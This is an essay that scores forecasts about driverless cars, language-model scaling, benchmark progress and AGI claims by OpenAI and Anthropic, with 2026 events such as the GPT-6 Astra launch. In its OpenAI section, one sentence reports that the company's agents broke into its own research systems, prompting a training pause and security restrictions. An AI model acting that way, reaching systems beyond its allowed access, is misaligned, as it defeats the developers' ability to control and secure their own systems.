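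Musk came much closer to claiming that, and his claim held up less well. When he said Tesla had all the pieces, one of them was a vision system from the supplier Mobileye. Ten months later Tesla was using its own software instead, and Musk said every car it was making had the hardware for full autonomy. Tesla has since dropped the radar and replaced the onboard computer more than once, and in January 2025 Musk conceded that many customers who had paid for self-driving would need a new computer. But he had also long insisted that cameras and learned software could drive a car without lasers. Many engineers doubted this, and Tesla's robotaxis now drive that way. They have driven too few miles without supervision to show whether they are as safe as Waymo's.

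Musk was also wrong about regulators, at least in Texas. A 2017 state law let companies run driverless cars there without a special permit. Tesla didn't offer the public rides in one until 2025, and then with a human monitor on board, so regulation can hardly explain the eight-year gap.

### Is a taxi in a mapped area what they promised?

A critic can fairly object that Waymo succeeded by shrinking the goal. Its cars stay inside areas that the company has mapped in detail, and remote staff can advise a car that has trouble proceeding. The service areas in Herger's list cover about 4,000 square kilometres, less than 0.1% of the country's land, although a much larger share of Americans live in them. Service can also be limited within a city. Waymo acknowledged in *From the road* (2026) that its cars did not yet carry passengers on freeways in Dallas when it opened to everyone there in August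 2026.

How much the objection matters depends on who made the promise. Google had said from early on that maps were a large part of its method, and Urmson suggested in 2015 that sharing cars might work better than selling them, though he thought it too early to know. A taxi that takes ordinary people across Phoenix with nobody at the wheel is close to what Brin described. It doesn't help a teenager in rural Montana, so Urmson's goal was met only for families who live where such taxis operate. The taxi is also far from the car Musk promised in 2015, which could drive itself on any road in any condition. Nobody has built that car yet, and his ratio is still rising.

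The speed of Waymo's expansion weakens the objection somewhat. If mapping were a severe restriction, each new city should take about as long as the first. Waymo needed more than a decade to open in Phoenix, but in September 2026 it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at once. This suggests most of the difficulty lay in learning to drive safely anywhere, though it is weaker evidence about deep snow or unpaved roads.

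### Insiders who disagreed

All these men were insiders, but in 2016 their forecasts for when driverless cars would arrive differed widely. Brin's ratio was 1.6, while Musk's main forecasts had ratios above 4. Brin's engineers had measured how far their cars could go without help, and he quoted the figure while explaining that it was too low. Musk seems to have relied more on how fast Tesla was improving. In September 2014 he said the technology would be ready in five or six years. Fifteen months later, just after Tesla released Autopilot, which mainly steered and changed lanes on highways, he said two years. If Tesla's first unsupervised rides in January 2026 count as success, the earlier forecast has a ratio of about 2 and the later one about 5. Success on highways had made his forecast worse, because it was evidence about the easy part of driving.

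Insiders could also be too pessimistic. By 2019 doubt had become common, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had been sceptical for more than two years, remarked that his view was becoming "the common wisdom". That May a columnist excerpted in *Getting to autonomy* (2019) wished that his Tesla could pick him up at home in Palo Alto and take him to a garage in San Francisco without his help. He wrote that Musk's date for this was 2020, while Urmson, who had left Google by then, thought it would take three decades or more. Urmson may have meant cars that could do this everywhere. But by 2026, about seven years after the column, a Waymo could make the trip, though the columnist would still have had to watch the road in his own Tesla.

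## Scaling language models: when insiders were closer than outside forecasters

Most builders of driverless cars expected them too soon, but in the same years a few people at OpenAI were much closer to right about language models. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who led much of its research before he co-founded Anthropic in 2021, thought a fairly simple program would keep gaining abilities with more computing power, data and parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). Many other researchers expected such programs to stop improving without new ideas.

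The evidence that they believed this as early as 2017 comes largely from their own later accounts, and people tend to remember having more foresight than they did. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) is better evidence because it recorded the expectation before OpenAI had built the models that would test it. Amodei was a co-author, and Sutskever commented on drafts.

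### What the scaling law predicts

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in text people have written. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss is zero if the model gives every actual next token a probability of 100 percent, and it rises as those probabilities fall.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve:

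L = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

Here L is the loss and N is the number of parameters, and the formula assumes that the model has enough data and training time. The curve is a power law, so doubling N lowers the loss by the same percentage however large the model already is. Each doubling multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, which is a reduction of only about 5 percent.

For the largest model in the study, 8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ 1.5 billion is about 58,700, and 58,700^0.076 is 2.30. A loss of 2.30 means the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of e^−2.30, or 10 percent. The same steps give the other rows.

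| Parameters | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the actual next token |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1.5 billion | 2.30 | 10% |
| 175 billion | 1.60 | 20% |

The last row shows the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI announced a few months later and which was more than a hundred times as large as any model in the study. GPT-3 didn't have unlimited data, so the formula slightly underestimates its loss. But OpenAI reported that GPT-3's loss stayed close to a second law from the same paper, which relates loss to computing power. Under that law, ten times the computing power lowers the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much, so anyone who acted on the paper had to be willing to spend enormous sums on small improvements.

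The researchers also found that they could change the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 with little effect on the loss. If that held for larger models, progress would depend mainly on money and chips, not on finding a better network shape.

They expected the curve to end at some point, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can reach a loss of zero. Two of their formulas also contradicted each other for models of around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, so they wrote that the laws must break down at or before that point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, likewise treats scaling laws as descriptions of the measured range, because the slope can differ outside it.

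Part of the practical advice in OpenAI's 2020 paper "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" was wrong. It recommended that a lab with ten times the computing power make its model five times as large and use only twice the data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that data should grow about as fast as the model, and their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed much larger ones. So OpenAI's researchers were right that scale would keep helping, but they had not yet worked out how best to divide computing power between model size and data.

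### From loss to abilities

People want language models to write programs or solve equations, but the formula predicts only a model's loss. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss would bring better results on useful tasks, and that smooth improvement "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose a mathematics problem takes ten steps, all of which a model must get right. If it gets each step right 80 percent of the time, it solves 11 percent of such problems. At 95 percent per step it solves 60 percent, and at 99 percent it solves 90 percent. Someone who watches only the score will see the model go suddenly from poor to good at mathematics, even though its accuracy on each step improved gradually.

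The insiders' claim in 2020 was therefore modest. They thought their results "strongly suggest that larger models will continue to perform better". This prediction gives no date for any ability and falls far short of claiming to know the path to AGI. The measurements behind it were public, so anyone who doubted that language models would improve quickly could have read them and changed their mind.

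### Steinhardt's forecasters

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well the best AI systems would do on four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Through Hypermind, a company that pays forecasters for accuracy, sixty to seventy people gave a range of probabilities for each June from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022).

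| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU: exam questions, from school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2: recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version: recognising images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU, the two tests for language models, both fell outside the range that forecasters had given a 90 percent chance. The forecasters had expected a MATH score of about 52 percent in 2025, so progress was nearly three years ahead of their forecast.

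The miss on MATH was so large partly because of chance. Google published the 50.3 percent result, from a model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. The previous record was about 7 percent. If Google had waited a day, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic about 2022, but they would still have been badly wrong about how long 50 percent would take.

Perhaps the forecasters didn't try very hard, since the average payout was only about $80 per benchmark. But Steinhardt also paid around $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to predict the 2026 MATH score. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50 percent even then.

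Knowing the field did not help much either. Steinhardt's group had created MATH, yet he had expected even slower progress than the forecasters did. At least one person told the group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. These doubts had some basis, since larger models had so far done only slightly better on MATH than smaller ones. Steinhardt suspects that the typical machine learning researcher would have predicted progress less accurately than his forecasters, though he found no recorded predictions to check this against.

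Steinhardt's forecasts for the following year were more accurate. He registered them in July 2022, and the June 2023 results, 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU, both fell well within his range, as he reported in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). He attributes the MMLU gain mainly to larger models trained on more data. The MATH gain also depended on how researchers trained the model to write out its steps.

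One reader commented on that post that he had entered two of the forecasting contests but skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. This is a clear example of an insider's advantage, but it was only a lead of months, about a model that already existed. The researchers who bet on scaling in 2020 relied instead on their willingness to extend a published curve. None of them is on record with a number for MATH in 2021, so we can't calculate how many bits they would have gained on Steinhardt's forecasters.

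### A tournament with experts and superforecasters

A larger contest allows a better comparison between people who know AI and people who are good at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict events connected with AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and to try to persuade one another where they disagreed. Some were experts in one of these subjects. Others were superforecasters, generalists who had done exceptionally well in earlier contests. By 2025, the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

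One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened. QuALITY tests whether a program understands long passages of text.

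| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups were too pessimistic, but the experts were clearly less so. They gave the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6%, about 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%, which put them 1.9 bits ahead on that question. Their lead averaged 1.5 bits over all four questions. A forecast of even odds on the Olympiad would have beaten the experts by another 2.5 bits. The four questions are not independent tests, since all of them depended on language models improving quickly. The experts did not necessarily work at a leading lab, so their lead is stronger evidence that knowing the field helps than that private information does.

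The climate questions make the experts' lead less impressive. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

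The experts were more optimistic than the generalists about both AI and carbon capture. Their forecasts were more accurate than the generalists' for AI, which advanced quickly, but less accurate for carbon capture, which did not. Across all the questions scored so far, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

### When AI researchers changed their minds

Surveys show that the wider field changed its view slowly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, whose combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061.

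By late 2019, OpenAI's researchers were already measuring their scaling curves. That autumn, for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers, who gave a date of 2060 for a slightly easier goal. As a group, 49 people who had also answered in 2016 moved their date later, from 2062 to 2076, though the shift could be due to chance in so small a sample. But the 2019 respondents had noticed some progress with language. They expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, while the 2016 respondents had said 2059.

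The forecast was still 2060 in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that it fell in a single year to 2047, the date that Sarma and colleagues cite. The survey covered 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out. Researchers outside the labs thus made their big revision once they could use the models themselves, more than three years after the scaling paper.

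The 13-year fall is less reliable than it sounds. Half the respondents gave the year for a stated probability, and the other half gave the probability for a stated year. The first group's answers put the even-odds date 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away, so the wording made a bigger difference than the eventful year between surveys did. Even 34 years was shorter than the 2022 survey's 37, though. On the 32 tasks that both surveys covered, the dates were only one year earlier on average.

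### Mathematics in 2026

Two of the tasks that Grace and colleagues' respondents considered hardest were in mathematics. They gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems fit for the top journals within 22 years, and the same chance of solving a famous open problem within 27. The survey gave the Millennium Prize problems as an example of the second task. There are seven, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each.

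OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026, about three years after the survey, a ratio of roughly 0.1. It then released 706 significant results on one day. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of code, which independent mathematicians checked with several programs.

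More recent forecasts were wrong too. In 2025 the institute behind the tournament began surveying a panel of 339 experts every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2030, and a 60 percent chance by 2040. Later, superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved before the end of 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis was solved within that time. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of it might come in 2050.

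In March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt bet money that AI would not produce a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. He conceded the bet in 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* (2026).

Predictions about AI's own forecasting ability followed a similar pattern. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the Forecasting Research Institute quoted two guesses about when AI would match the best human forecasters. Nate Silver, known for his election forecasts, said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. In July 2026 the institute judged that AI had probably matched superforecasters on its own test (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). In another contest that summer, ten professionals finished slightly ahead of the ten best programs, but Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer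 2026 Results*, found the gap far too small to distinguish from luck. Cowen does not work at an AI lab, so an outsider could get this right.

All these errors are in the same direction, which is strong evidence that outside forecasters expected AI progress to be slower than it was. They are weaker evidence that insiders are accurate, because most of these milestones have no forecast from inside a lab to compare with the outsiders' forecast, and an insider who had promised everything by 2023 would also have been wrong.

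### How far the good record reaches

Unlike AGI, a benchmark has a fixed set of questions and an answer key. In the tournament, accurate near-term forecasters did not share any particular view of the long-run risks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a similar pattern among 421 people, many early in their AI careers, who forecast the state of the field at the end of 2025. Those who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because one thinks the scores matter less. The AGI dates that the institute's panel gave in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) will stay unscored for years.

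Success in mathematics also does not guarantee success elsewhere. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Computers can check proofs, which makes it easy to give a model feedback on whether it has succeeded, but there is no such test for a wedding plan.

People also remember the bet on scaling because it succeeded. Lenat had been just as sure that Cyc would start to learn once it was big enough. OpenAI made other bets in the same years, including a robotics team that it closed in 2021. The scaling bet deserves more credit than a lucky guess, since its backers first published measurements and said where the curve should fail. Sarma and colleagues, who are sceptical of most methods of forecasting AGI, count scaling laws among the few inputs with real predictive value. But success on one well-measured claim doesn't automatically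 make the same people's later predictions credible.

### What scaling left out

The 2020 path also turned out to be incomplete. Kaplan and colleagues had studied models that learn by predicting text. The models that reached Olympiad gold were also trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the final answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This training produced the reasoning models that Altman called "the next paradigm", starting with o1 in September 2024.

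On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, the best score was 2 percent until OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had scored 24 percent. The scaling law for text prediction did not predict that jump, because it describes a different kind of training. Outsiders adjusted quickly once the result was public. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters expected a score of 40 percent by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 40.7 percent. Their revenue forecast was much less accurate. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

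If the insiders were betting that bigger text predictors would be enough, the need for reinforcement learning proved them wrong. A defender can reply that reinforcement learning was decades old, that OpenAI had used it to play video games since its early years, and that it too improves with more computing power. Amodei has said that his notes from 2017 allowed for it. But those notes were internal, and the paper that outsiders could read in 2020 dealt only with predicting text. Someone who extrapolated its curve would have correctly predicted that models would improve but missed one of the main reasons why.

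## OpenAI: knowing how to build AGI, and two dated goals

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) predicted only that larger models would perform better. Sam Altman went much further in January 2025 when he claimed to know how to build AGI, but he did not describe the method. He also wrote that AI development had taken "many twists and turns" and that the company expected more, which suggests that it still had things to discover. Perhaps he meant that he knew the general direction but expected surprises.

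Two weeks later, he asked fans to lower their expectations. This did not retract his claim, since people can know how to build something they haven't built yet. But the rumours that prompted his request suggest that many readers thought the claim included a date, though it didn't.

### Agents in the workforce

Altman accompanied the claim with a dated prediction that agents might start doing the work of employees during 2025 and "materially change" what companies produce. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer at the time, gave examples such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

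A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport concluded in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that "none of that ended up happening". He wrote that agents had become good at programming, but nothing comparable had appeared for other kinds of work. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites, spent fourteen minutes failing to pick an entry from a drop-down menu.

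This verdict is a little harsh. Newport credits the success of the two best-known programming agents, Claude Code and Codex, to "previous years", but Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI released its Codex agent that May. So 2025 brought agents that could do useful work in one well-paid profession, and Altman had spoken only of "the first" ones. He had also said "may", so his prediction could hardly have failed outright.

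The part about changing companies' output was less accurate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its researchers work, describes the median researcher's use of coding agents at the start of 2026 as "modest amounts". If agents had not yet changed much at a company that builds them, they had probably not changed much at most others. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at OpenAI's customer prices. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote that 2026 was the year this way of working took off at OpenAI, as it had for "pretty much everyone else".

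At OpenAI, the agents' total running time overtook the researchers' working time in about June 2026. If that is when agents materially changed the company's output, the change took seventeen months instead of the twelve Altman predicted, a slippage ratio of 1.4. The ratio is probably higher for ordinary companies.

Weil's examples took longer. Fried reported that when OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it showed a video of Astra looking for a meal and booking a tennis court while doing other jobs, and said the model could draft a tax return from a wage statement. A good demonstration is weak evidence of reliability, as the driverless cars showed. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that most people still did not use AI to operate their computers at work.

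### The research intern

Altman set two more dates in an October 2025 livestream. He thought it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). "Plausible" is a weak forecast, but he also called the two goals the "core thrust" of the company's research.

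The October wording didn't specify what an intern should be able to do. By March 2026 OpenAI had settled on tasks that would take a person a few days, Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. So OpenAI had published the most important part of its definition six months before it graded itself.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If OpenAI is right, it met the goal on time, with a ratio of about 1.

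OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which was the figure that drew most attention. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, warned that this may sound like three extra researchers for each human one. OpenAI got the number by adding up the hours that agents ran and dividing by eight. Agents therefore run for about 25 hours per human workday, which four agents could do in a little over six hours. An agent that spends an afternoon making no progress adds as much to the total as one that spends it finding a serious bug. The figure could also understate the agents' contribution, because an agent may finish in ten minutes what would take a person all day.

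Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI program to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once.

This does not contradict OpenAI's definition, which allows for human direction, as human interns need help too. But four to eight hours is at most one working day, and the definition mentions tasks of a few days. OpenAI acknowledges that agents need a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks, so longer tasks probably need more. On the other hand, the data end in July, and many of these tasks must have gone to models weaker than Astra.

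OpenAI also left tasks out of its success rate when its program could not determine the outcome. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, and the program finds 40 successes, 10 failures and 50 it can't judge. The reported success rate is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent. OpenAI did not give the number of uncertain cases in the text of its report, so the effect on its reported rate is unknown.

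Some of the less formal evidence is quite persuasive. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Fewer people came in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Attendance wasn't designed to measure progress, so it is less likely to be biased in the company's favor. Each researcher also ran more experiments than ever before, but OpenAI points out that they also had much more computing power.

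### What an outside check would need

Gear Live (2026) complained that OpenAI had set and defined the goal, measured the results and graded itself. The Human Genome Project also graded itself, but it published the sequence, so any biologist could look for gaps. Outsiders can't see the tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave their agents or the work the agents produced. In OpenAI's favour, it published facts that weaken its announcement, such as how often people had to step in, and called its measurements preliminary.

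In a proper check, someone outside the company would choose the research tasks before seeing what the model could do. Otherwise the sample would contain only tasks that researchers already thought worth giving to an agent. The testers would time skilled people on the same tasks, so that "a few days" was measured rather than estimated by a program. Graders would judge the results without knowing whether a person or an agent had produced them.

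OpenAI's definition doesn't specify the success rate that counts as a pass or how much help a person may give, so the testers would also have to set numbers for both. If a job takes a researcher 24 working hours, an agent that takes 2 hours to direct saves 22 hours, while one that takes 20 hours to direct saves 4. OpenAI's definition could count both as a success.

Even an agent that passed would speed up research less than one might expect. Suppose writing code and running experiments take 60 percent of a researcher's time, and agents make that part ten times as fast. The work then takes 40 + 6 = 46 percent as long as before, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. With infinitely fast agents it would still go only 2.5 times as fast, because people would be doing the other 40 percent at the old speed. OpenAI makes the same general point, warning that the tasks hardest to automate will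 become the bottleneck.

### "AGI has arrived"

Three days before the report on the intern, OpenAI launched Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that AGI was here or nearly so. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. He left others to decide whether Astra met their own standards. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that perhaps the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He also admitted he had been wrong to expect AGI to arrive at a moment everyone could agree on.

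Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, put it more bluntly on X on 6 September, writing "AGI has arrived" and crediting Astra. It was the second time he had declared this in 2026, according to TechSpot (2026). *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'I think we've achieved AGI'* (Field, 2026) reports that he first made the claim on a podcast, and that he seemed to back away from it slightly soon afterwards. Huang sells OpenAI its chips and knows how many it uses, but that doesn't tell him much about what the model can do. On the same day as Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

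Altman was less enthusiastic on a podcast shortly before the launch. He said AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", but he also called it an "irrelevant marketing term" and "very poorly defined", as Information Age reported. His January 2025 statement that he was confident of knowing how to build AGI as people traditionally understood it is harder to assess because, twenty months later, he thought the term too vague to matter.

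The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, tried to do the scoring for them. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test has general acceptance. It therefore compares Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the years. These are some of the results it collected:

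| Test | What the model has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Complete tasks by operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do technical jobs by typing commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |

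These are remarkable scores for one system, but nobody has tried Astra on several of the other proposed tests. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether a machine can go into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Another test is whether it could hold ordinary human jobs. The AGI Society also warns against giving Astra credit for what other models did. For example, a stronger internal model produced the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI released that month, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check.

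Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the test conditions. It scored 62.7 percent under the standard setup, where the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down, and 99.9 percent when the testers used OpenAI's own method of preserving its hidden reasoning between requests. With the second setup, it needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96 percent of the levels. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, calls the result a major milestone but maintains its position from the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

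Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, offered to eat his hat if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. He is probably right that it can't, but his standard is stricter than OpenAI's. The company's charter requires only that a system outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", so a system could qualify and still fail at some simple tasks. Testing whether Astra meets that standard would take evidence from workplaces, and neither Brockman nor Huang offered any. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* takes the opposite view to Walsh's and accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence.

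On a podcast released on December 6, Altman went further, saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", meaning a point at which AI advances too fast for people to follow. He gave no date and said it was hard to have strong intuitions about what models much smarter than people could do, according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). This claim is even harder to score than one about AGI, because the singularity has no agreed threshold either.

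### Insiders who think something is missing

Brockman claimed more strongly than Altman ever had that OpenAI knew the path to AGI. In a spring 2026 interview, Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said there had been a debate about how far text models could go, and that OpenAI had "definitively answered that question — it is going to go to AGI". He also said the company could see how to build "much better models" that year. That prediction came true. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model before Astra, had scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

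Several people with similar experience thought that an important idea was missing. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, whose bet on scaling had done so much for OpenAI, said on a podcast that the age of scaling had ended and AI was returning to an age of research. He thought models generalised far less well than people do, and that making them a hundred times larger would improve them but not transform them. He expected machines that could learn as well as people in five to twenty years. Yann LeCun, who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist at the end of 2025, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He wants to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves, for instance by watching video. Both men now run companies founded on the idea that a different approach is necessary, so they have a stake in their scepticism, as Brockman does in his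 confidence.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later worked on Tesla's driverless cars, disagreed mainly about the date. In October 2025 he said the industry was making "overpredictions" and should be talking about the decade of the agent, not the year. He partly revised this in February 2026, when he wrote that coding agents had basically not worked before December but had worked since. By that account, Altman's prediction for 2025 came true for programmers only in December, too late to change companies' output that year.

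François Chollet, then at Google, made the most testable objection. In August 2024 he argued that language models could not scale to AGI because they relied on patterns from their training and did poorly on unfamiliar problems. He helped found ARC Prize and had designed the first ARC test to measure this weakness. When o3 did well on that test in December 2024, he accepted that it could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier models could not. In 2025 he cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five.

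Before ARC Prize launched the third version of the test, its staff expected that AI would need many more moves than people to learn a new game, even when it succeeded, but Astra's results proved this wrong. The results count against the view that systems developed from language models can't deal with novelty, at least in small games with fixed rules. They count less against Chollet's original argument, which was about models that mainly predict text, because Astra's developers added a great deal to text prediction.

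Brockman declined to discuss Astra's architecture, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI needed a new idea between January 2025 and September 2026. He did give one example of a surprise. Two years earlier, he said, people at the company would have thought that an agent needed to keep enormous amounts of text in view at once, but an agent with a smaller view could get "unreasonably far" by writing notes to itself. The path was easier than expected in that respect, which also means that OpenAI had not fully known it.

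Brockman considers it a detail whether a system's memory is part of the network or a page of notes, and whether the system uses a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. If the path can include any of these designs, almost any successful AI system would count as confirmation that OpenAI was on it, and LeCun's might too.

(One remark that seems to put Altman among the doubters does not belong here. In January 2024 he said there was "no way to get there without a breakthrough", but he was talking about the energy that future AI would need.)

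### What the 2028 goal would add

Since January 2025 OpenAI's general approach has continued to work, and its agents have gone from struggling with a drop-down menu to handling much of the routine work of AI research. This is good evidence that Altman knew of an approach that could still produce a lot of progress. It is weaker evidence that the approach leads all the way to AGI, because the founders of AI also had programs that kept improving for a while.

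The goal for March 2028 would test the missing part better, because research largely consists of finding new ideas. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text the agents produce. That share is a poor measure of importance, since a researcher can abandon a project in one sentence and then need thousands of lines of code for the next one. But it fits OpenAI's description of the intern as working on well-defined tasks, which someone else has to define.

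If OpenAI had a system that could choose good problems and solve them, it could know a path to AGI without already having all the ideas, because the system could find the rest. Altman's claim could then turn out to be right even if Sutskever and LeCun are right that discoveries are still missing.

Nobody can yet judge whether OpenAI has met the goal, because the company has not said precisely what the researcher must do. Altman's "legitimate AI researcher" could be a system that makes important discoveries, or one that works through a list of minor improvements. OpenAI now describes a system that works "under human supervision" to advance AI and make it safer, but has not said how much supervision. A useful definition would require, for example, that the system propose and test improvements to a model, that outside researchers reproduce them, and that the gains exceed those of a human team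 with the same computing power. OpenAI would have to publish the definition well before March 2028.

The company might also miss the date on purpose. It wrote in September that it did not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself, and in December Altman said governments would need to limit how fast and how far that process goes. OpenAI has already slowed some work for safety. After its agents broke into its own research systems in July, it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it put extra security restrictions on Astra, and the computing power used for such training on Astra-type models fell by 59 percent in a week. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the reduction. A short pause of this kind would therefore hardly excuse missing the goal by years. A long pause imposed by governments would, and forecasters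 would then learn little from the missed date about whether OpenAI had known the way.

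## Anthropic: 90% of code, and powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic gave two dates earlier than March 2028, when OpenAI's automated researcher is due. In March 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within months. That month Anthropic also said it expected "powerful AI", its term for something at least as capable as AGI, in late 2026 or early 2027. The first deadline has passed, and the second is at most seven months away.

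### Ninety percent of whose code?

Amodei made the first prediction in an interview, where he said he thought AI would be writing 90 percent of the code "in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it. He also said that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and make the main design choices, so he was predicting only who would write the code.

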